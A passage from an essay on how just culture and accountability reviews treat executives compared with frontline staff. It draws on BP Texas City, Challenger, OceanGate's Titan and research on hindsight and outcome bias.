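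One of Thompson's examples is the 2010 explosion on a drilling rig BP was operating in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Managers had approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed, and supervisors had ignored early warnings about equipment. A national commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved the companies significant time and money. Investigators could trace many of these decisions to people who had the authority to choose differently. Yet Thompson argues that in disasters like this, the harm is greater than those individuals can reasonably answer for, even together.

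He therefore also looks at who designed the organisation, and who knew of a flaw in it and had the power to correct it. In the invented company, an investigator would ask why the chief executive could amend a safety rule alone and why the head of safety had no veto. These arrangements existed before anyone proposed an early launch, so an investigation confined to those three weeks would miss them.

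Reviewers partly choose how far back to trace the causes of a failure. *The plurality of accountability (sinks)*, in the newsletter backofmind, retells an analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster by the political scientists Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart. One account blames people at the booster manufacturer who disregarded warnings about its rubber seals in cold weather. Another blames poor communication between the manufacturer and NASA. A third blames NASA's change from calling off a launch over any safety concern to going ahead unless someone could identify a specific danger. A fourth blames the competition for funding that made NASA keep to a busy schedule. All four can be true, but each puts different people under review, with more senior people in the wider accounts.

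### Questions written for executives

Reason's underlying aim still applies to executives as much as to nurses, and it would be unfair to put a nurse through a test from which her chief executive is exempt. The tools therefore mostly need rewording for executives, though the new questions would have to differ a good deal from the old ones.

| Question for frontline staff | Question for an executive |
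|---|---|
| Which act was unsafe? | Who could have stopped the decision, and what did each of them know? |
| Did the person knowingly violate a procedure? | What did the old rule protect people from, and what protected them after the executive changed it? |
| Did the person recognise the risk? | What warnings did the executive receive, and what could she have learned by asking? |
| Would a comparable peer have done the same? | Would a prudent person with no stake in the race have accepted the risk, counting harm to outsiders as fully as gains to the company? |
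| Were there gaps in the person's training? | Did the executive create the deadlines, incentives or reporting lines that made the mistake likely? |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Has the executive weakened safeguards before, including when no harm followed? |

These questions can separate cases that Reason's original tree would classify alike as blameless error. Suppose the chief executive never read the safety warning, launched to every user at once and had no plan for withdrawing the model. She does badly on almost every question. Now suppose she read the warning, moved the medication tests into the two weeks that remained, released the model to a small group and wrote down what would make her withdraw it. She still cut the tests from six weeks to two, and people may still have been harmed, but she can reasonably claim to have taken care.

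The reworded questions are much harder to use. A hospital manager can often apply the older tests to a nurse using an interview, a rota and a training record. Reviewing the release decision would require board papers, private messages and forecasts from before the launch, as well as a reviewer with authority over the chief executive. That reviewer should be independent, but Thompson points out that overseers also need detailed knowledge of an organisation, which they tend to get from experience inside it and from friends who work there.

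Executives might also respond by keeping warnings off paper, since a written warning would count against them later. Hand's ruling on the tugs suggests a partial remedy. The court held the tugs liable because they lacked the means to receive the forecast that should have turned their masters back. An investigator could likewise fault an executive for arranging not to receive warnings.

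## Whether just culture policies protect workers or managers

Critics make two complaints about just culture policies, often without distinguishing them. One is that the policies excuse workers and never examine managers. The other is that managers run the policies and use them to discipline workers. Both can be true of the same company. It can address the first by examining managers' decisions too, but the second requires someone other than those managers to run the process.

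Reason's culpability decision tree gives some support to both complaints. *Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008), by researchers from Leiden University and the oil industry, examined a version of the tree that many oil and gas companies used. If a manager decided that the system had induced a worker's error, the worker escaped blame and management had to correct the system. Nobody asked who had let the system get that way, although supervisors often knew about rule-breaking and tolerated it to get the job done.

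The diagram also put workers on the defensive, and those at one offshore operation called it "Seven ways to get yourself sacked". It ran from left to right, starting with the worst cases, and much of it covered levels of discipline, so people seemed guilty until they proved otherwise.

### Dekker's argument about who judges

The complaint about discipline rests largely on Dekker's question of who gets to draw the line between acceptable and culpable acts. If culpability is a judgement about how to describe an act, and not a property of the act, then whoever chooses the description largely decides who has to answer for the accident, and may gain from that choice. So an organisation should settle who judges before it argues over where the line goes.

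Dekker supported the claim about culpability by examining questions from Reason's tree. Calling an act a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong, though people often have to adapt written rules to real conditions. Training that one assessor considers deficient may look normal to another, or even better than the industry standard. Definitions of negligence have the same problem because they rely on words such as "normal" and "reasonable" that somebody has to interpret.

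One of his cases shows how much the description of an error matters. Towards the end of an operation, an anaesthetist reached into a drawer that held two vials, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One drug paralysed the patient and the other reversed the paralysis. He took the wrong vial and gave more of the paralysing drug, though the patient came to no harm. A manager could call this carelessness and send him for retraining. But his colleagues told him that they had made the same mistake and knew about the danger, and none of them had spoken up. Their accounts make the error look more like a problem with how the hospital stored its drugs, or with whether anaesthetists felt able to change anything.

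The argument doesn't need its most disputable claim, that culpability is never a property of the act. Someone who thinks some acts are reckless can still accept that a judge with an interest in the answer will often get it wrong. Taken strictly, the claim would even weaken the complaint about managers, because if there were no correct verdict, a manager who blamed a nurse unfairly would not have made a mistake. Dekker partly avoids this problem by preferring the descriptions that do most for future safety. He did not object to people judging culpability as long as they recognised that they were making a judgement.

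Much of his paper concerns courts. He pointed out that a European directive barred states from taking legal action against people who report incidents, except for gross negligence, but let each state's courts decide what counted as gross negligence. An employer is in the same position if it promises not to punish honest mistakes and then decides which mistakes were honest.

Inside organisations, Dekker wanted a safety department outside the chain of command to handle incidents, so that the worker's direct manager need not be the first to respond. He also wanted to give the worker's peers a say in what happened next and to end penalties such as suspension. These changes would help protect a nurse from a supervisor with something to hide. They would do less about an accident that resulted from a budget decision, since a safety department usually answers to the people who set the budget.

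### How workers and leaders see the policies

Heraghty, Rae and Dekker (2020), in *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms*, studied the perceptions of people involved in five workplace accidents. The subtitle refers to a just culture policy that "gets done to you". They concluded that retributive measures, which aim to punish somebody for an accident, harmed people's mental health and the organisation's learning and performance. The language of the accident analysis also affected whether people were willing to take part.

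All five cases involved retribution, so the study cannot show how often just culture policies lead to retribution or how workers fare without it. The study is also not independent support for Dekker's argument, since he was one of the researchers.

Staff can think well of a reporting system and still doubt that they will be treated fairly. In *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture*, a survey of 212 nurses, 86 per cent of responses about the quality of the reporting process were positive. Only 53 per cent were positive about "balance", which covers fair treatment over errors, and 40 per cent were negative. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that healthcare organisations mostly base their response to an error on how much harm it did, which Marx had warned against. This may partly explain the lower score for balance.

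Leaders tend to rate safety culture more favourably than other staff do. Skaar, Leonardsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture*, surveyed operating theatre staff in six Norwegian hospitals. Unit leaders and administrators had about ten times the odds of giving their unit a better safety rating compared with surgeons, and about four times the odds compared with nurse anaesthetists. But only 217 of the 1,230 people invited took part, including 19 unit leaders and administrators, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The survey also covered safety culture as a whole, of which discipline is only one part.

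For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 18 doctors and medical students and two managers at one English hospital trust. Both managers had heard of just culture, but only one of the doctors and students had, a senior doctor. Junior doctors and students worried that investigators would make them scapegoats or overlook organisational causes. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a child died.

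Yet the researchers also watched five meetings, where staff kept names out of the discussion and looked for organisational causes. No junior doctors attended the two meetings that reviewed incidents across the trust, so some of the people most afraid of the process were not there to see it. The researchers could only watch meetings where everyone had agreed to be observed, and people may behave better when they know they are being watched. Even if the process was fair, the junior doctors' fears could still discourage them from reporting.

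### The "Just Culture" policy at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. Less than a year earlier, the refinery's managers had introduced a policy called "Just Culture". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the managers used the policy.

The refinery already had serious problems with its equipment. In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured and the fire did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining the pipework, but nobody did. Staff later found that some of the pipes were thinning, and the refinery restarted the unit without repairing them. BP's own investigators reported "intimidation to meet schedule and budget".

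A separate review that May found that staff generally followed policies and procedures, with some variation between units. The refinery's managers nevertheless responded with a campaign against rule-breaking. The "Just Culture" policy was to punish wilful breaches but not genuine mistakes, and the head of the refinery increased punishment to create a "culture of discipline". On paper, the policy was fairly close to what Reason had recommended, although Reason made an exception for unworkable rules and Marx would have objected to treating every wilful breach as punishable.

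In September, hot water and steam killed two workers and burned a third as they opened a pipe. They thought they had isolated it, and there was no valve to let them check. The head of the refinery said in a review that nobody had violated the work rules. Yet the following month, a presentation to BP's senior executives about the year's deaths described the problem mainly as casual compliance and tolerance of personal risk, and listed "Just Culture" among the remedies.

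In July the refinery's leaders had told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that, to save capital, they would choose controls that depended on people over new hardware wherever possible. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". Later that year, BP's refining executives ordered a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. The head of the refinery told them the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. The "Just Culture" policy gave managers a way to judge workers who made mistakes under these conditions, but nobody could use it to judge the decision to reduce the margin for error.

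Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported in January 2005 that many felt blamed when they got hurt. Employees also thought that investigators settled on operator error too quickly. The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences" and that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

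The policy probably didn't create this fear, which seems to have been common across BP. A 2004 company survey found that mistakes might be held against people in all its business units. Rule-breaking was also a real problem. Operators did not follow procedures during the start-up that led to the explosion, and had not followed them for some time. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

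But stricter discipline for operators would not have repaired the equipment. Managers knew before the start-up that three devices needed for safe operation, including the gauge, were faulty. All the deaths occurred in or near trailers, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found were as close as 121 feet to a drum that vented flammable liquid. According to Claims Journal (2007), Carolyn Merritt, the board's chair, said that BP's executives and directors either did not get audits about the risk of major accidents or failed to respond to them.

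### Meeting Expectations

In a 2008 paper, Hudson and colleagues used Texas City as a case study and noted that the older just culture model had not prevented the explosion. They also mentioned another accident to which the model's use seemed to have contributed. One of the victims of that accident was on a final warning.

Their replacement, Meeting Expectations, starts from the reasons people break rules. Earlier research on North Sea offshore staff had found that four factors explained 64 per cent of the variation in how much rule-breaking people reported. People broke more rules if they expected to have to, felt skilled enough to manage without them, saw opportunities for shortcuts or worked from poor plans. Managers have a good deal of influence over this, since they plan the work and the industry deliberately recruits people who show initiative. The model divides non-compliance into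 six types:

| Type | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of understanding | Misunderstands what a rule requires | Most workers at an explosives plant spoke only Spanish, but the plant had no procedures in Spanish |
| Failure of awareness | Does not know that a rule exists | A contractor starts a hazardous job without a briefing |
| Situational | Cannot do the job and follow the rule | There is too little time, or too few people |
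| For the company's benefit | Takes a shortcut that superiors seem to want | An operator avoids a required shutdown to keep production going |
| For personal benefit | Takes a shortcut for personal reasons | A worker skips a safety check because it is too much bother |
| Exceptional | Departs from a rule in a new or extreme situation | Survivors of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster jumped into the sea instead of waiting at their muster stations |

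The model attaches consequences to each type of rule-breaking, for both the worker and the line managers above. If workers misunderstood a rule or had never heard of it, someone higher up should answer for that. Managers are also responsible for unworkable procedures and for shortcuts they tolerated for the sake of production. Even when a worker broke a rule for selfish reasons, the company should ask whether managers knew and condoned it. Not knowing is a poor defence, because the managers then have to explain how they were managing.

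Workers keep some duties, such as reporting bad procedures and refusing to use dangerous ones. Consequences can also include rewards for a worker who admits something they could have kept secret, and for that worker's manager.

Anyone who applies the model to a specific incident first has to take a course and pass a test. The initial training takes about 20 minutes and raised people's accuracy in identifying the types of behaviour from below 50 per cent to above 85 per cent, according to a 2007 master's thesis by Dominika Biela, one of the paper's authors. Untrained people saw many kinds of non-compliance as reckless and many ordinary errors as non-compliance. Both mistakes count against the worker, so an untrained manager may be too harsh even without wanting a scapegoat.

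"Accuracy" here presumably means agreement with the people who designed the model. Training of this kind should make verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't settle Dekker's question of who should give them. The figures also don't show whether managers would classify their own conduct, or their boss's, as accurately as they classify a worker's.

### How far up the model reaches

At Texas City, Meeting Expectations would have held supervisors accountable for letting operators overfill the tower for years, whether the supervisors condoned it or failed to notice. It could also have held managers accountable for leaving the faulty equipment in use, if operators had to break rules to work around it.

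The model would probably not have caught the executives who ordered the 25 per cent cut, because setting a budget is not non-compliance, even if the budget makes an accident more likely. A review can sometimes trace a worker's violation to a budget. If a crew skips a check because it has too few people, that is situational non-compliance, and its managers would have to explain the shortage. But the review depends on someone lower down breaking a rule or making an error. If a neglected pipe bursts while everyone is following the rules, nothing may trigger a review.

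The hypothetical chief executive who cut safety testing from six weeks to two would escape blame for a similar reason. She changed the rule itself, so everyone below her complied with it.

The model also leaves judgement inside the company. Hudson and colleagues expected that managers who had so far escaped scrutiny might not find the model fair, and advised giving them extra attention. They reported that trade unions on both sides of the Atlantic responded positively. There appears to be no published evaluation of whether companies that adopted the model disciplined fewer workers or examined more managers.

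More recent tools put less emphasis on punishing workers, but they still mostly start with the workers' behaviour. Magnin (2024) describes a railway process in which managers should ask what to change in the system and for the operators, instead of what penalty to apply. The Australian Constructors Association's *Applying Fair Just Culture Principles in Decision Making* (2019) is broader in principle, since it recognises that people "at all levels" may develop unsafe patterns of behaviour.

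Diane Chadwick-Jones, a safety consultant, describes how a large energy company replaced its just culture flow chart with eight questions. One asks whether a supervisor or other authority figure told or influenced the person to act as they did. In the company's database of reviews, most adverse events involved faulty procedures, a lack of resources or training, or a confusing workplace, and the company did not discipline anyone in the vast majority of cases.

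That is encouraging for workers, but the database may overstate how common these causes are, because several of the questions direct reviewers towards them. Chadwick-Jones herself advises companies that have no just culture process not to create one, because it could add bureaucracy. The questions also don't examine the role of executives. A reviewer has to ask whether the worker had the resources to do the job, but not who decided how much to provide.

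## Hindsight and local rationality as a defence for executives

Executives who face blame after a disaster can borrow an argument that safety researchers usually make for nurses and pilots. It relies on local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and attention. In steps, the argument is:

1. People who know how a decision turned out overrate how foreseeable the result was.
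2. People do what makes sense to them at the time.
3. It is unfair to blame someone for a decision that made sense at the time and looks foolish only in hindsight.
4. Executives are people, so all of this applies to them.
5. Blaming an executive after a disaster is therefore as unfair as blaming a nurse after an error.

Leaders have some claim to the argument, since the research behind it grew partly out of a case in which leaders were blamed. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalled that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his first experiments. Wohlstetter described how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals of the attack that were hard to pick out beforehand.

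### How much the outcome changes the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short passages about real but obscure events. One passage described a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible results. Others read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the four as the true result, usually falsely.

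Students who were not told a result gave Britain a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 comparisons across the passages, learning of a result raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the result, but the average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. Another 94 students predicted the answers of people who did not know the result, and the gap was still 8.7 points. Reviewers face much the same task when they apply the substitution test.

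Hindsight bias is probably real but modest, and replications have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists failed replications by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). Two reviews that pooled earlier studies found average effects of 0.35 and 0.39.

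Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when its result was bad. It can occur even when everyone knows the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died.

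This result has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. Even the few participants who thought the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success. When the operation succeeded, participants were also slightly more likely to think that most people would have chosen it. A bad result could therefore make a reviewer less likely to pass someone on the substitution test.

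Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision closer to an executive's, which was whether to pay for a precaution. They played 76 Stanford students a recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under Learned Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

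Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24 per cent of them wanted to hire the operator. Others heard it at a trial after a flood, and 58 per cent held the city liable for not hiring one. In a third group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56 per cent held the city liable.

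Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that people may underestimate a danger that has not yet materialised. If so, the planning group was too complacent, and the students at the trial may have been right. The experiment also left out the usual instruction on the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap between the two groups.

*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence about executives. In two studies, insolvency lawyers, accountants and other specialists, most of whom investigated or decided on liability in their work, read about a chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. Some also read that the company later went bankrupt.

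In the first study, specialists who knew of the bankruptcy thought the plan was worse, but on average they estimated that its chance of failing had been only 52 per cent, against 48 per cent among those who did not know. In the second study, the figures were 42 and 34 per cent. Knowing of the bankruptcy made specialists hold the chief executive more responsible in the first study but not in the second, possibly because everyone in the second had to imagine the bankruptcy before answering.

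In the second study, some specialists also read a version in which the company recovered. They rated the plan better than those who read no ending, and the difference was larger than the one produced by a bankruptcy. Executives therefore benefit from outcome bias when their gambles succeed. Unlike nurses, who rarely get a bonus for a shift without incident, a chief executive who has collected bonuses for good results is badly placed to argue that a bad result is irrelevant.

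### The business judgment rule

American company law already gives directors a version of the hindsight defence. Under the business judgment rule, directors are not usually liable for a decision that turned out badly if they informed themselves properly, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Judges mostly examine how the directors reached the decision rather than whether it was a good one. Part of the rationale, as Strohmaier and colleagues explain, is that a carefully considered decision can look like a rash guess years later, when everyone knows the outcome.

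Engert and Goldlücke (2014) examined this rationale with an economic model in *Why agents need discretion*. They found that the right amount of leniency depends on how a company pays its managers and how accurately courts can assess decisions. If courts make many mistakes, they should not impose liability for poor business judgement. Better evidence about what a manager knew may therefore weaken the case for leniency.

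It is less clear whether the rule covers executives. PropertyCasualty360's *Business Judgment Rule under Attack* (2014) says courts disagree about officers, the senior managers who run a company under its board. In 1989, courts in Pennsylvania and California refused to let officers use the rule, but a federal court in Georgia allowed it in 2012.

Hindsight alone cannot justify a special rule for directors, because it distorts judgements about doctors and city officials too. O'Connell and Boutros (2002) considered a similar approach for doctors in *Treating Medical Malpractice Claims under a Variant of the Business Judgment Rule*. Another reason to protect directors is that shareholders generally want them to take risks, and can limit their own losses by investing in many companies. Patients and passengers have not agreed to such risk-taking, and they cannot spread the risk to their lives.

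The rule mainly concerns directors' liability to their own company and its shareholders, so it does not decide what the company owes to people it injures, and it does not prevent a board from dismissing a chief executive for poor judgement. Directors who never set up a way to hear about serious risks also cannot easily rely on it, because they may have breached a separate duty of oversight.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

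A reviewer can sometimes learn from the outcome without being biased. Baron and Hershey thought it reasonable to use the outcome as evidence when the decision-maker knew things the reviewer does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. In their example, if all we know is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision. Executives often know far more than the people reviewing them, and may have legal and financial reasons to withhold what they know.

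Scholars disagree about how far this point goes. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that much of the evidence for hindsight bias is misguided. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* replies that psychologists often recognise the principles behind his criticism. *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts lack a systematic approach to outcomes as evidence. The heart operation case avoids most of this dispute because the students had all the relevant information that the physician had. In a real review, the people judging an executive seldom have all the relevant information that the executive had.

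Still, hindsight could be particularly unfair to executives for two reasons. Fischhoff found that the less likely a result had seemed, the more people raised their estimate of its odds after learning that it had happened, and the disasters for which executives face blame are usually rare. Hindsight also changes which facts seem important. The passage about Nepal said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that Britain had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those who did not know the result.

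A memo that predicted an accident will probably look more important after the accident than it did before. The head of a large company may receive hundreds of warnings a year, most of them about things that never happen, so finding one that came true proves little by itself. A reviewer needs to know how serious the warning looked beside the others, who sent it, and what the executive did about it.

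### What executives control

An executive usually has more opportunity than a nurse to deal with a warning properly. A nurse may have seconds to react to an alarm while looking after several other patients. An executive deciding on a budget or a launch date can often take days, ask for a second opinion or postpone the decision. The defence is stronger in crises that leave executives little time.

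Executives also influence what they know. Local rationality starts from the knowledge and attention a person had. It is usually fair to take these as given for a nurse, because someone else arranged the staffing and equipment. But an executive helps decide which reports reach the top and what happens to people who bring bad news. If an executive punishes objections, staff will stop raising them, and the executive may sincerely believe that all is well. The executive is partly to blame for that belief, even though it explains the next decision.

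Applying local rationality to frontline staff often shifts attention to executives, because executives set many of the conditions that make a shortcut sensible. An executive may also have had little choice, but she needs to show what the constraints were and what she did to change them.

The third step in the argument is the weakest. Nearly every decision makes sense to the person who makes it, including the decision to commit fraud. If that were enough to excuse people, a just culture could never punish gross negligence or sabotage. Investigators use local rationality to find out why somebody acted as they did, and it works well for that. To excuse the person, they also have to show that the person's beliefs and priorities were reasonable for someone with the same job, information and time.

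Frontline staff often pass this further test because they had little time and little control. Executives sometimes pass it too, but comparing them with nurses isn't enough to show that they do. Fischhoff wrote that it was unfair to castigate people who err in fallible systems "without admitting to that fallibility and doing something to improve the system", and improving the system is largely the chief executive's own job.

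### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the booster rockets. In *Assessing Responsibility*, Sanders retells the events before the launch, drawing on a paper by the business ethicist Patricia Werhane.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had worried about the seals since early in development. Several shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals. After seventeen successful flights, NASA's booster manager called the damage "accepted and indeed expected". The day before the Challenger launch, with the temperature about to fall below that of any previous launch, between 14 and 22 Thiokol engineers formally protested.

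Thiokol's vice president of engineering, himself an engineer, at first supported the company's engineers and refused to agree to the launch. NASA argued that there was no sound evidence that the cold would affect the seals. He was then asked to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he gave in.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely kept to NASA's rules, although many people had seen misconduct. She also concluded that each safe return with a damaged seal had made the damage seem more normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Werhane recognised the organisational pressures too, but she also blamed individual engineers and managers for not taking personal responsibility.

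Sanders was more cautious about blame and proposed that people are not guilty if anyone acting responsibly in their position would have done the same. Someone who agonised over the decision, and did not culpably neglect information they could realistically have obtained, is not guilty. This resembles the substitution test but compares the person only with people acting responsibly, so a manager cannot pass merely because every other manager at NASA had also grown used to damaged seals.

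Vaughan's account largely explains why the damage did not alarm the managers. The engineers could not say how large the risk was, and hindsight makes their case look stronger than it did that night. But they were the specialists, and they objected before the launch. Successful launches in warmer weather were weak evidence about a colder day, and nobody had officially tested the seals' flexibility below 47 degrees Fahrenheit. The managers had no good evidence that the launch was safe, and they could have waited for warmer weather. One can fault their decision on these grounds without knowing what happened to the shuttle.

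The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. This gives them a better excuse than Thiokol's vice president, who heard the objections and overrode them. The NASA officials still have to explain why a protest by more than a dozen engineers never reached them.

### The loss of the Titan

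Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, trusted his own decisions enough to pilot Titan, the company's experimental submersible. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing him and the four other people aboard. Surfing Complexity's *The problems that accountability can't fix*, a blog post about the US Coast Guard's 2025 report on the accident, lists the report's main criticisms of Rush. He sacrificed safety to business goals, lacked the engineering expertise he needed within the company, and kept all authority for himself. He also promoted a culture that suppressed signs of trouble, and people who spoke up lost their influence or their jobs.

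Rush scored the risk of each dive and gave the last one 35, close to the average of 36 for the earlier dives. Surfing Complexity concludes that accountability could not have prevented the accident, because Rush already faced the worst possible penalty for being wrong, his own death, and still misjudged the danger. He also had a business to keep going, which gave him a reason to dive that conflicted with his interest in staying alive.

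This is a good argument against relying on penalties to correct a leader's mistaken beliefs, though a much weaker one against blaming him. Rush's presence on board is strong evidence that he thought Titan was safe, so the dive was locally rational. But he had removed or ignored the people most likely to correct that belief, which helped keep it from being tested. Sharing the danger doesn't show that he took reasonable care of the four people who went with him.

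Under Marx's scheme, a sincere misjudgement like Rush's would call for coaching. His staff had in effect tried to coach him, and he had the power to refuse. Surfing Complexity recommends that people with different perspectives check one another's judgement, and that someone free of the business pressures have the authority to declare an activity unsafe. Nobody at OceanGate had that authority over Rush.

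### Reviewing a decision without hindsight

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome doesn't work. Neither does warning them about hindsight bias or rewarding them for unbiased answers, according to earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed. But a review can change what reviewers see and what they have to do, without giving executives immunity.

One way to limit hindsight is to admit only documents dated before the event. For Challenger, reviewers would see the engineers' protest and the lack of tests below 47 degrees, but not the demonstration with a piece of O-ring that the physicist Richard Feynman gave after the accident. In the hypothetical release of an AI model after shortened tests, they would see the head of safety's warning but not the hospital admissions.

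Documents also help because memory is unreliable. Fischhoff described a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. An engineer may likewise remember a vague worry as a firm prediction, and an executive may remember being surer of the danger than she was. An estimate written down before the decision protects both from this error.

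However, the choice of documents can reintroduce hindsight. If an investigator searches the files for warnings about the part that failed, all the warnings the reviewers receive will look prophetic. They should also see similarly serious warnings that came to nothing, and the evidence that reassured the executive.

A stricter safeguard is to use reviewers who do not know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by the legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp to split trials, so that jurors would judge negligence before learning what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but saw enormous practical difficulties, since jurors would probably guess that an accident had occurred. A company could make guessing harder by including files on similar decisions that turned out well. That could work for an obscure budget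 cut, but not for a case as well known as Challenger, which any aerospace engineer would recognise.

Reviewers who already know the outcome can write down specific reasons why events might have gone differently. In earlier studies, this reduced hindsight bias when people had to state their reasons. The judge in the drawbridge experiment only asked students to think about alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. Strohmaier and colleagues also mention raising the standard of proof, which would protect executives from some unfair verdicts but would also clear more executives who had been careless.

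Companies can also review risky decisions that have not led to harm, though Baron and Hershey observed that we seldom set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. By Rush's own scores, Titan's earlier dives were about as risky as the last one, so condemning only the fatal dive shows outcome bias. Reviewers could have examined the earlier dives before anyone died.

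## Backward-looking and forward-looking accountability

Even a fair review of an executive's decision doesn't settle what should happen next. After a disaster, some people who demand accountability want a resignation, while others want someone to fix the hazard. A resignation is a form of backward-looking accountability, in which a person answers for what they did and may be sanctioned for it. Fixing the hazard is part of forward-looking accountability, in which a person is responsible for repairing the harm and preventing it from happening again.

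Dekker took this distinction from Virginia Sharpe's *Promoting Patient Safety* (2003), a report for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. In her account, the backward-looking sense concerns praise and blame, as when a colleague says a nurse was responsible for harming a patient. The forward-looking sense comes from a person's role, as when we say parents are responsible for their child's welfare. It concerns how people set goals and try to meet them, so it applies before anything has gone wrong. An error that harmed nobody gives a manager responsible for safety a chance to prevent the next injury, even though it is irrelevant to a malpractice claim.

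Philosophers often define the forward-looking sense as A owing it to B to make sure that X happens. A can delegate the work, but must then supervise whoever does it. In the backward-looking sense, it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X. Dekker, in *A new Just Culture algorithm* (2013), asked who should be accountable for making changes and for assessing whether they work. His question covers A and X, but he did not say to whom A owes the changes, or what follows if they never happen.

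Iris Marion Young (2005) drew a similar distinction in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, writing about sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and several layers of contractors could separate its head office from a garment worker. Young's "liability model" assigns responsibility to a particular agent who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to the process that produces the harm, including shoppers, shares responsibility for changing that process. How much each person should do depends partly on their power to influence it. In her later book, *Responsibility for Justice*, she added their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

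Young meant her social connection model for harm that nobody can trace to particular people's actions, not as an excuse for executives. She called the idea of responsibility as blame indispensable, and thought managers who put productivity above workers' health should be liable for the harm. Investigators can often trace a budget cut or a launch date to the executive who approved it, so that executive may be responsible under both models.

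### Answering, blaming, sanctioning and repairing

The word "accountability" covers four things that need not go together:

| | What it involves | What it normally requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The executive explains the decision to someone entitled to ask | The decision fell within her responsibilities |
| Blaming | Others judge that she acted wrongly | She did wrong, and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses her |
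| Sanctioning | She loses something, such as pay, her job or her liberty | Someone with authority over her finds her at fault |
| Repairing | She makes good the harm or removes the hazard | She has the means to do it |

An executive with a good excuse can answer for a decision without being blamed for it. She can also owe repair without deserving punishment. Kelly (2018), in *Reparative Justice*, argues that someone can be at fault enough to owe repair without being fully culpable, because full culpability requires more than wrongdoing. No-fault compensation goes further, since an injured patient has to show that medical care caused the injury but not that anyone was negligent.

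A defendant can also pay compensation without accounting for what happened. Sharpe describes the writer Sandra Gilbert, whose husband died after a medical error. Gilbert settled her malpractice claim, but the defendant never apologised and she never learned the full details of the case.

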